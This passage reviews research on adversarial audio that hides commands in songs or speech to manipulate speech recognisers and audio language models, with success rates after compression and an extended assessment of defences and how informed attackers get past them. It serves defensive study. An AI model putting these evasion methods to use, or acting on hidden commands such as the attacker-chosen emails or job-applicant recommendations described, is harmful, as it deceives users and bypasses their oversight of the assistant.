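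The table shows the share of clips in which the model's output contained the attacker's exact words. The number after each codec name is its bitrate in kilobits per second.

| Verdict and model | Uncompressed | Opus 16 | Opus 128 | MP3 128 | AAC 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-produced, Qwen2-Audio | 97.5% | 17.5% | 100% | 95% | 85% |
| Human-produced, Qwen2.5-Omni | 95% | 22.5% | 92.5% | 85% | 65% |
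| Human-produced, Audio Flamingo 3 | 97.5% | 2.5% | 97.5% | 95% | 65% |
| No copyright match, Qwen2-Audio | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 100% | 88.9% |
| No copyright match, Qwen2.5-Omni | 100% | 28.9% | 100% | 100% | 84.4% |
| No copyright match, Audio Flamingo 3 | 100% | 20% | 100% | 97.8% | 77.8% |

The attack worked after MP3 and AAC compression even though the optimisation used only Opus. Compression at 128 kilobits per second is therefore not a reliable defence against this attack, although very strong compression still stopped most of it. Roh and colleagues ran the codecs themselves and didn't upload anything to Spotify or YouTube. YouTube's copyright system compares tracks with a database of known recordings, so audio that fools a language model wouldn't necessarily fool it.

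The attack changed the music a great deal. The average SNR was 3.9 dB in the first task, where the perturbation had about 64% of the song's amplitude, and 0.0 dB in the second, where it was as strong as the song. Halving the permitted change to the codec's description improved these averages by only about 1 dB. CommanderSong's over-the-air songs, which most listeners found abnormal, had similar SNRs.

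EnCodec alters a sound wave slightly even without an attack, which could account for part of the difference. The researchers checked this on 19 of the copyright clips by comparing each altered clip with a normal EnCodec copy. The SNR was still only −1.1 dB, so most of the change came from the attack. A version of the attack using another neural codec reached 13.7 dB but produced the false verdict for only 37% of the clips, even without compression.

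Roh and colleagues acknowledge that the added energy is audible, but write that the clips keep the character of their genre and wouldn't seem obviously corrupted to a casual listener. They ran no listening test to support this. An uploader who wants to earn money from a track needs people to enjoy it, so an obvious distortion could defeat the purpose even if nobody recognises it as an attack.

Attacks hidden in music survived AAC compression much better than those hidden in speech. On two of the three models, the banking recordings almost never worked after compression, while most music clips still did at 96 kilobits per second or more. The researchers found that the share of the perturbation's energy below 400 Hz was 1.4 times as large in music as in speech. They argue that AAC preserves the perturbation because bass in the music masks it. However, codecs normally store masked sounds less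 precisely, so AAC may instead preserve the bass range well because the music itself is strong there.

The language of the carrier also seems to matter, at least for speech. In a third experiment, the goal was to make the model recommend unsuitable job applicants after hearing their interviews. Before compression, this worked on Qwen2-Audio for 92% of English recordings but only 29% of Mandarin ones. The model's instructions were in English in both cases. The speakers and interviews also differed, so language may not be the only cause. Nobody has repeated the comparison with sung lyrics.

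CodecAttack also requires white-box access, and a recording made for one of the three models didn't work on the other two. Each recording took about eight minutes to prepare on one high-end graphics processor. In a small test with three music clips, the attack reliably produced answers of up to eight words at all but the lowest bit rates, but it failed with 32-word answers. Eight words would be enough for a simple tool request, but the researchers tested such requests only with speech.

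## Defences tested against altered songs

A speech recogniser can usually understand "open the door" even with some background noise or over a poor phone line. A hidden command is often more fragile, because the attacker alters the song only as much as the recogniser requires. Many of the defences that researchers have tried on altered songs use this difference. The software makes a slightly changed copy of the incoming sound, transcribes both versions and compares the texts. Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, express the rule as:

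*raise an alarm if d(C(x), C(g(x))) > t.*

Here x is the incoming sound, g the change applied to it, C the recogniser and d the difference between the two transcripts. A low threshold t catches more altered songs but also rejects more genuine commands. A simpler version transcribes only the changed copy, so a hidden command has no effect if the change removes it.

### Added noise and lower sampling rates

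Yuan and colleagues tested two defences in 2018. The first added random noise to songs containing the command "open the door". With the noise at about 3% of the song's power (an SNR of 15 dB), songs made to be given to the recogniser as audio files almost always failed to trigger the command. Songs made to be played over the air, as an attacker would play them to somebody's device, still worked most of the time because the researchers had designed them to withstand random noise.

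They then lowered the sampling rate, which is the number of times per second a recording stores the height of the sound wave. Going from 8,000 to 5,600 Hz, or 70% of the original rate, removes everything above 2.8 kHz, because a recording can contain only frequencies below half its sampling rate. At 5,600 Hz, none of the file-test songs worked and only 8% of the over-the-air songs did. The optimisation of the over-the-air songs had accounted for noise but not for the loss of upper frequencies.

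Yuan and colleagues add that the recogniser still recognised "the input audio" 91% of the time, but they don't specify which input. *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (2018) treats the figure as a detection rate. That doesn't fit the other results, because if 0% and 8% of the hidden commands survived, the detection rates should be 100% and at least 92%. The figure more likely describes ordinary spoken commands after downsampling, since the test was meant to show that the defence stops altered songs without stopping genuine users. If so, about one genuine command in eleven would fail, which would annoy people who use an assistant every day.

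The same paper reports a separate test on 25 altered songs supplied by Yuan and colleagues. Kaldi still recognised the command in two songs (8%) after the researchers halved the sampling rate, and in one (4%) after they rounded the sample values more coarsely.

Chen and colleagues tested downsampling on songs made for Devil's Whisper. They took recordings that had worked on IBM's speech service after playback through a loudspeaker, lowered the sampling rate, and then restored it to 8,000 Hz. When they lowered the rate to 5,600 Hz, 20% of the recordings still worked, and at 5,200 Hz none did. The service still transcribed human and synthetic speech correctly, although the paper gives no error rate. They warn that an attacker who knows the lowered sampling rate could prepare a song to work at that rate.

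Downsampling also did better than added noise in *Towards the Transferable Audio Adversarial Attack via Ensemble Methods* (2023), which compared the two using 20 altered recordings on Baidu, Alibaba and iFLYTEK services.

### Smoothing, and why later attacks survive better

Smoothing replaces each sample with the average or median of its neighbours, which evens out small, rapid changes in the sound wave. Only one of the 25 CommanderSong files still worked after smoothing. Zheng and colleagues found that the lightest smoothing cut the success rate of Occam's files from 100% to 20%, and slightly stronger smoothing stopped them all. For NI-Occam, the success rate fell only from 60% to 40%, and stayed at 40% with the stronger smoothing.

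Fang and colleagues report that smoothing had minimal effect on ZQ-Attack. The table compares how well the various attacks withstood downsampling.

| Altered recordings | Sampling rate after reduction | Highest frequency kept | Share that still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommanderSong, file test | 5,600 Hz | 2.8 kHz | 0% |
| CommanderSong, over the air | 5,600 Hz | 2.8 kHz | 8% |
| CommanderSong, 25 supplied files | 8,000 Hz | 4 kHz | 8% |
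| Devil's Whisper, recordings sent to IBM | 5,600 Hz | 2.8 kHz | 20% |
| Devil's Whisper, recordings sent to IBM | 5,200 Hz | 2.6 kHz | 0% |
| Occam | 12,000 Hz | 6 kHz | 0% |
| NI-Occam | 12,000 Hz | 6 kHz | 30% (60% without the defence) |
| ZQ-Attack | 10,000 to 14,000 Hz | 5 to 7 kHz | over 95% |

At 12,000 Hz, the defence stopped every Occam file, half of the NI-Occam songs that had worked and hardly any of ZQ-Attack's. Occam's files only just produce the command, while the other two attacks include more features of speech. These defences depend on the hidden command being fragile, so they work less well the more it resembles real speech to a recogniser.

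Downsampling may still be useful despite ZQ-Attack's result, because the lowest rate that Fang and colleagues tried keeps nearly twice the frequency range of the settings that worked in 2018 and 2019. Even *ALIF* (2024), whose attack works mainly within the frequency range of speech, calls downsampling an effective defence overall. But downsampling to 5,200 Hz also removes much of the sound that distinguishes consonants such as "s" and "f", so it could cause more errors with genuine commands, especially in a noisy room.

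*Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) is one of the few recent papers to test such defences on music. It tested filtering, MP3 compression, added noise, coarser sample values and a sampling rate of 12,000 Hz, and found that the adversarial music was somewhat resistant to them. Some settings were very mild. The added noise, for example, had less than a millionth of the signal's power, compared with about 3% in the CommanderSong test. The paper also reports that the processing didn't fully restore the meaning of the original speech and could make the speech less usable.

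*IO-RAE* (2026) tested several defences, including the noise defence from CommanderSong, on speech altered to protect the speaker's privacy. The defences weakened the targeted attacks to varying degrees, but the recognisers still got the original words wrong nearly every time. Preventing correct transcription is much easier than producing a chosen command, so this result is weak evidence about hidden commands in songs.

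### Comparing parts of a recording, or several recognisers

The 2018 paper on temporal dependency proposed another comparison, in which the software transcribes the first half of a recording by itself and checks whether the text matches the beginning of the full transcript. The two usually agree for ordinary speech. In one altered speech recording, the full transcript was a request to cancel a medical appointment, but the first half alone came out as "he goes cancer".

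This check caught all 25 CommanderSong files. Zheng and colleagues later measured its AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen altered recording as more suspicious than an ordinary one. Guessing would score 50%. The check scored 100% on Occam's recordings but 68% on NI-Occam's. In Fang and colleagues' tests, it missed every ZQ-Attack command.

ZQ-Attack also got every command past MVP-EARS, a defence that compares the transcripts of several recognisers. This works well only if an altered song fools one recogniser and not the others. As attacks transfer better between recognisers, the recognisers are more likely to make the same mistake. Running several of them on every command would also take a lot of computing power.

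### Attackers who know the defence

Most of the tests above are weak because they used songs whose makers had not prepared for the defence. An attacker may read about a defence in a paper or work out how it behaves. In CommanderSong's noise test, for example, the same defence stopped nearly all the songs made without noise but hardly any of those made with it.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined thirteen published defences against various kinds of adversarial input, including the half-transcript check. Nearly all of the original papers had tested their defence against attackers who knew about it, but Tramèr and colleagues got around all thirteen, at least in part. The researchers who built twelve of the defences accepted the results, and those who built the thirteenth did not reply. The paper on the half-transcript check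 had claimed that the check withstood informed attackers, but according to Hussain and colleagues, the new attack got past it every time with very little extra perturbation.

A defence may survive one informed attack only because the attack was poor. Tramèr and colleagues argue that a convincing case for such techniques needs a much stronger test, not that all of them are worthless.

*WaveGuard*, by Hussain and colleagues, contains one of the more thorough tests of defences for speech recognisers. It compares five changes to the sound. The first three are lowering the sampling rate, rounding the sample values more coarsely, and filtering. The fourth reduces the sound to a Mel spectrogram, a coarse picture of how strong each frequency range is at each moment, and rebuilds a recording from it. The fifth, linear predictive coding, describes the sound using a simple model of the human vocal tract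 and rebuilds it from that description.

The table shows the share of recordings that the detector classified correctly. The attacks targeted DeepSpeech and used speech recordings as carriers. The last three columns are for attackers who knew the defence, and the limit on perturbation size increases across them.

| Change to the sound | Attacker unaware | Informed, lowest limit | Informed, twice the limit | Informed, eight times the limit |
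|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower sampling rate | 100% | 50% | | |
| Coarser sample values | 98.5% | 50% | | |
| Filtering | 99.5% | 50% | | |
| Mel spectrogram | 100% | 95.5% | 84% | 50% |
| Linear predictive coding | 100% | 86% | 72.5% | 50% |

Against informed attackers, the three simpler methods did no better than guessing. The other two failed only when the perturbation's peak reached about 15% to 18% of the recording's peak, whereas 0.5% was enough without a defence. Both rebuild the audio mainly from the features that matter for understanding speech, so an attacker has to change those features instead of hiding the perturbation in details that get discarded.

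Hussain and colleagues regard this as a success because listeners would clearly hear such a large perturbation. That may not protect anyone when the perturbation is in a song, because hardly any listeners understood the commands in the Devil's Whisper songs, which had perturbations of 25% to 40% of the song's amplitude. The comparison is rough because *WaveGuard* measures peaks, but it suggests that a defence for music has to withstand larger perturbations than one for clean speech.

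False alarms could also be more common with music. The vocal-tract model is designed for a single voice, so when someone speaks a genuine command over a loud song, the model may distort the command enough to change the transcript. To measure this, researchers would need recordings of people using an assistant while music plays.

The defence requires a moderate amount of computing. On an ordinary server processor, DeepSpeech took 2.5 seconds to transcribe a recording. Rebuilding the sound took another 0.6 seconds with the Mel spectrogram and 0.8 seconds with the vocal-tract model. The company could run the two transcriptions in parallel to avoid a longer delay, but it would still have to transcribe every command twice.

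More recent research has tested neural codecs as defences, including EnCodec, which CodecAttack used to alter music. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) found that EnCodec stopped almost all of the paper's own attacks on an audio language model. Those attacks used noise, not music, and according to the paper, an attacker who knows about the defence could adapt to it.

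In *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) tested that possibility with speech. An attack designed without considering the codec raised the word error rate of OpenAI's Whisper recogniser from 5% to 38%. Three neural codecs reduced it to between 9% and 11%, while Opus reduced it only to 19%. The neural codecs also seemed to withstand a standard type of attack designed with the codec in mind, but a stronger attack of this kind raised word errors substantially. These attacks only had to cause errors, so the results don't show how well the codecs would block a particular command.

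The 2026 survey *Safety in Embodied AI* still lists compression, smoothing, downsampling and transcript comparison among the main defences for speech recognisers. It also lists AudioPure, which cleans the sound with a diffusion model, a neural network that removes noise step by step. In AudioHijack's 2026 tests on audio language models, *WaveGuard* did little better than guessing.

### Retraining the recogniser and watching for queries

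A company can also train its recogniser on altered recordings so that it learns to transcribe them correctly. Zheng and colleagues tried this with a small Kaldi model. NI-Occam's success rate fell to 30%, but the model's word error rate on ordinary speech rose from 10.69% to 19.82%. Making nearly all the altered songs fail reduced accuracy by about 20 percentage points. The researchers consider such losses unacceptable for a commercial product.

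The training was also slow, taking about ten days on six graphics processors for five hours of speech. If the time grew in proportion to the data, 1,000 hours of speech would take more than five years on the same machine. A large company has far more computing power, but the loss of accuracy would still be a problem.

A defence can also try to stop the attacker while he is still making the song, by looking for long series of similar queries. *Towards the Universal Defense for Query-Based Audio Adversarial Attacks* (2023) does this with audio fingerprints, compact descriptions that make similar recordings easy to match. It reports a detection rate of 84.74% for Devil's Whisper and notes that longer recordings are easier to detect because their fingerprints contain more information.

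This approach has little effect on genuine users, since few people submit hundreds of nearly identical recordings. It should work well against Occam, which needs up to 30,000 queries per song. But NI-Occam and ZQ-Attack send no queries while making a song, so the company would have nothing to detect.

### Detecting a loudspeaker

Altered songs have to be played through a loudspeaker, whereas most genuine commands come from a person in the room. A voice assistant that could tell the difference could ignore a hidden command without recognising it as one. Chen and colleagues mention earlier research that identified loudspeakers by detecting their electromagnetic field or by training a model on the sound. They did not test either method on their songs, and warn that playing the song from further away might avoid detection.

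A loudspeaker's magnetic field weakens quickly with distance, so measuring it is more practical for a phone held close to the source than for a smart speaker across the room. A model that analyses only the sound has a greater range, but it must still accept commands from an owner who speaks while the television is on. If it rejects every recording that contains loudspeaker sound, the assistant stops working whenever music is playing. Chen and colleagues suspected that Apple had made Siri ignore speech over music in 2019, but the evidence for this was weak. Loudspeaker detection could also exclude people who speak through a speech synthesiser because of a disability.

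When a smart speaker plays the song itself, subtracting its own playback from the microphone signal should remove much of the hidden command without inconveniencing the owner. The published tests don't show how much, because Chen, Zheng, Fang and their colleagues all used a separate loudspeaker. The method also doesn't protect against a song played on a radio or a neighbour's stereo.

### Recognising the owner's voice

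Voice matching checks who is speaking as well as what they say. Li and colleagues explain that the system builds a model of a person's voice from sample recordings, then accepts a speaker if a new recording is similar enough to that model. Zheng and colleagues noted in 2021 that some smart speakers, such as Apple's HomePod, first identify who is talking.

Voice matching can also be fooled. Zheng and colleagues tested Occam with audio files against commercial speaker recognition services, and it succeeded every time. But they left it to future research to make a single recording that fools both a speech recogniser and a speaker recognition system. This would be harder still for a song meant to reach many homes, because the same recording would have to match a different owner's voice in each one.

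Strict voice matching may reject the owner when they have a cold or speak from another room, but a more lenient check is more likely to accept other voices. Guests and children also need to use the assistant, so an owner might limit voice matching to purchases, messages and door locks, and let anyone turn on the light.

### Asking before acting

A request for confirmation works even if every other defence has failed, because the assistant checks the action rather than the sound. It can also stop mistakes unrelated to an attack. In the AudioHijack tests, Voxtral Mini's requests for confirmation prevented some of the unwanted emails.

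Confirming a command with a tap on a phone is safer than with a spoken "yes", because a loudspeaker can't produce a tap. A secret spoken code also helps against a song aimed at strangers. Amazon already offered an optional four-digit code for Alexa purchases when the dollhouse broadcast made the news in 2017. If owners chose their codes at random, a song containing one code would work in only about one home in 10,000. But people prefer memorable numbers, and anyone in the room can overhear the code.

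Each confirmation takes time, and people who have to approve every request may start approving them without paying attention. Confirmation therefore makes most sense for actions that cost money, reveal private information or are hard to undo. A hidden command to turn off the light would still work, but the owner could turn it back on.
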